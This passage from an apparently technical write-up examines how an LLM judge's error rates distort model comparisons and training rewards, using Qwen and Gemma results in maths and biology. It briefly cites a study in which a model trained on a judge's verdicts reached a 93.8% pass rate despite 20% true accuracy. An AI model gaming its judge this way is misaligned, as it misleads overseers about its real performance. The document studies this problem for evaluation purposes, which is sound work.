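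| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded any advantage for Gemma. The judge had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but gave an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the difference.

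The setup may have made the problem worse. The judge was given each model's reasoning without the final answer and had to assess whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the labels recorded only whether the final answer was correct. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers. Both judges may have been rejecting correct answers with thin or faulty reasoning, which would count as harsh errors under these labels.

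Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, as it did in biology, the models should not share error rates. An interval that includes zero is weaker evidence that they can. In maths the interval included zero, but the shared correction still produced a difference of almost 9 points between two nearly equal models.

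Small differences in a judge's error rates between models are hard to detect but can change the corrected scores a lot. Suppose two models are both correct 92.5% of the time, and the lenient judge rejects 4% of one model's correct answers and 6% of the other's. If the team used the same error rates to correct both models' scores, the corrected scores would differ by about 9 points. People would have to grade about 1,900 correct answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point difference in rejection rates. With that many human grades, the team could compare the models without a judge.

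Sharing error rates is most defensible for models of similar strength and style that answer the same questions. It fails badly once a model has trained on the judge's verdicts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the judge passed 93.8% of one arithmetic model's answers after training. Correcting that pass rate with the error rates from before training would give an estimated accuracy of about 93%, but the true accuracy was 20%.

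### Single verdicts and training rewards

Correcting a judge's average score doesn't show which of its verdicts are wrong. When 92.5% of answers are correct, about 94% of the answers the lenient judge accepts are correct, and so are about two-thirds of those it rejects. The correction changes none of these verdicts, so a team that uses the judge to filter answers for a training set still keeps the same wrong ones, and a student whose correct answer the judge rejected still has the wrong grade.

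The correction doesn't fix a training reward either. Applied to single verdicts, the formula gives a reward of 1.19 when the lenient judge accepts an answer and −3.57 when it rejects one. Correct answers then receive 1 on average and wrong answers 0, which are the intended averages. But a wrong answer that the judge accepts receives 1.19, the same as an accepted correct answer, so training still reinforces it.
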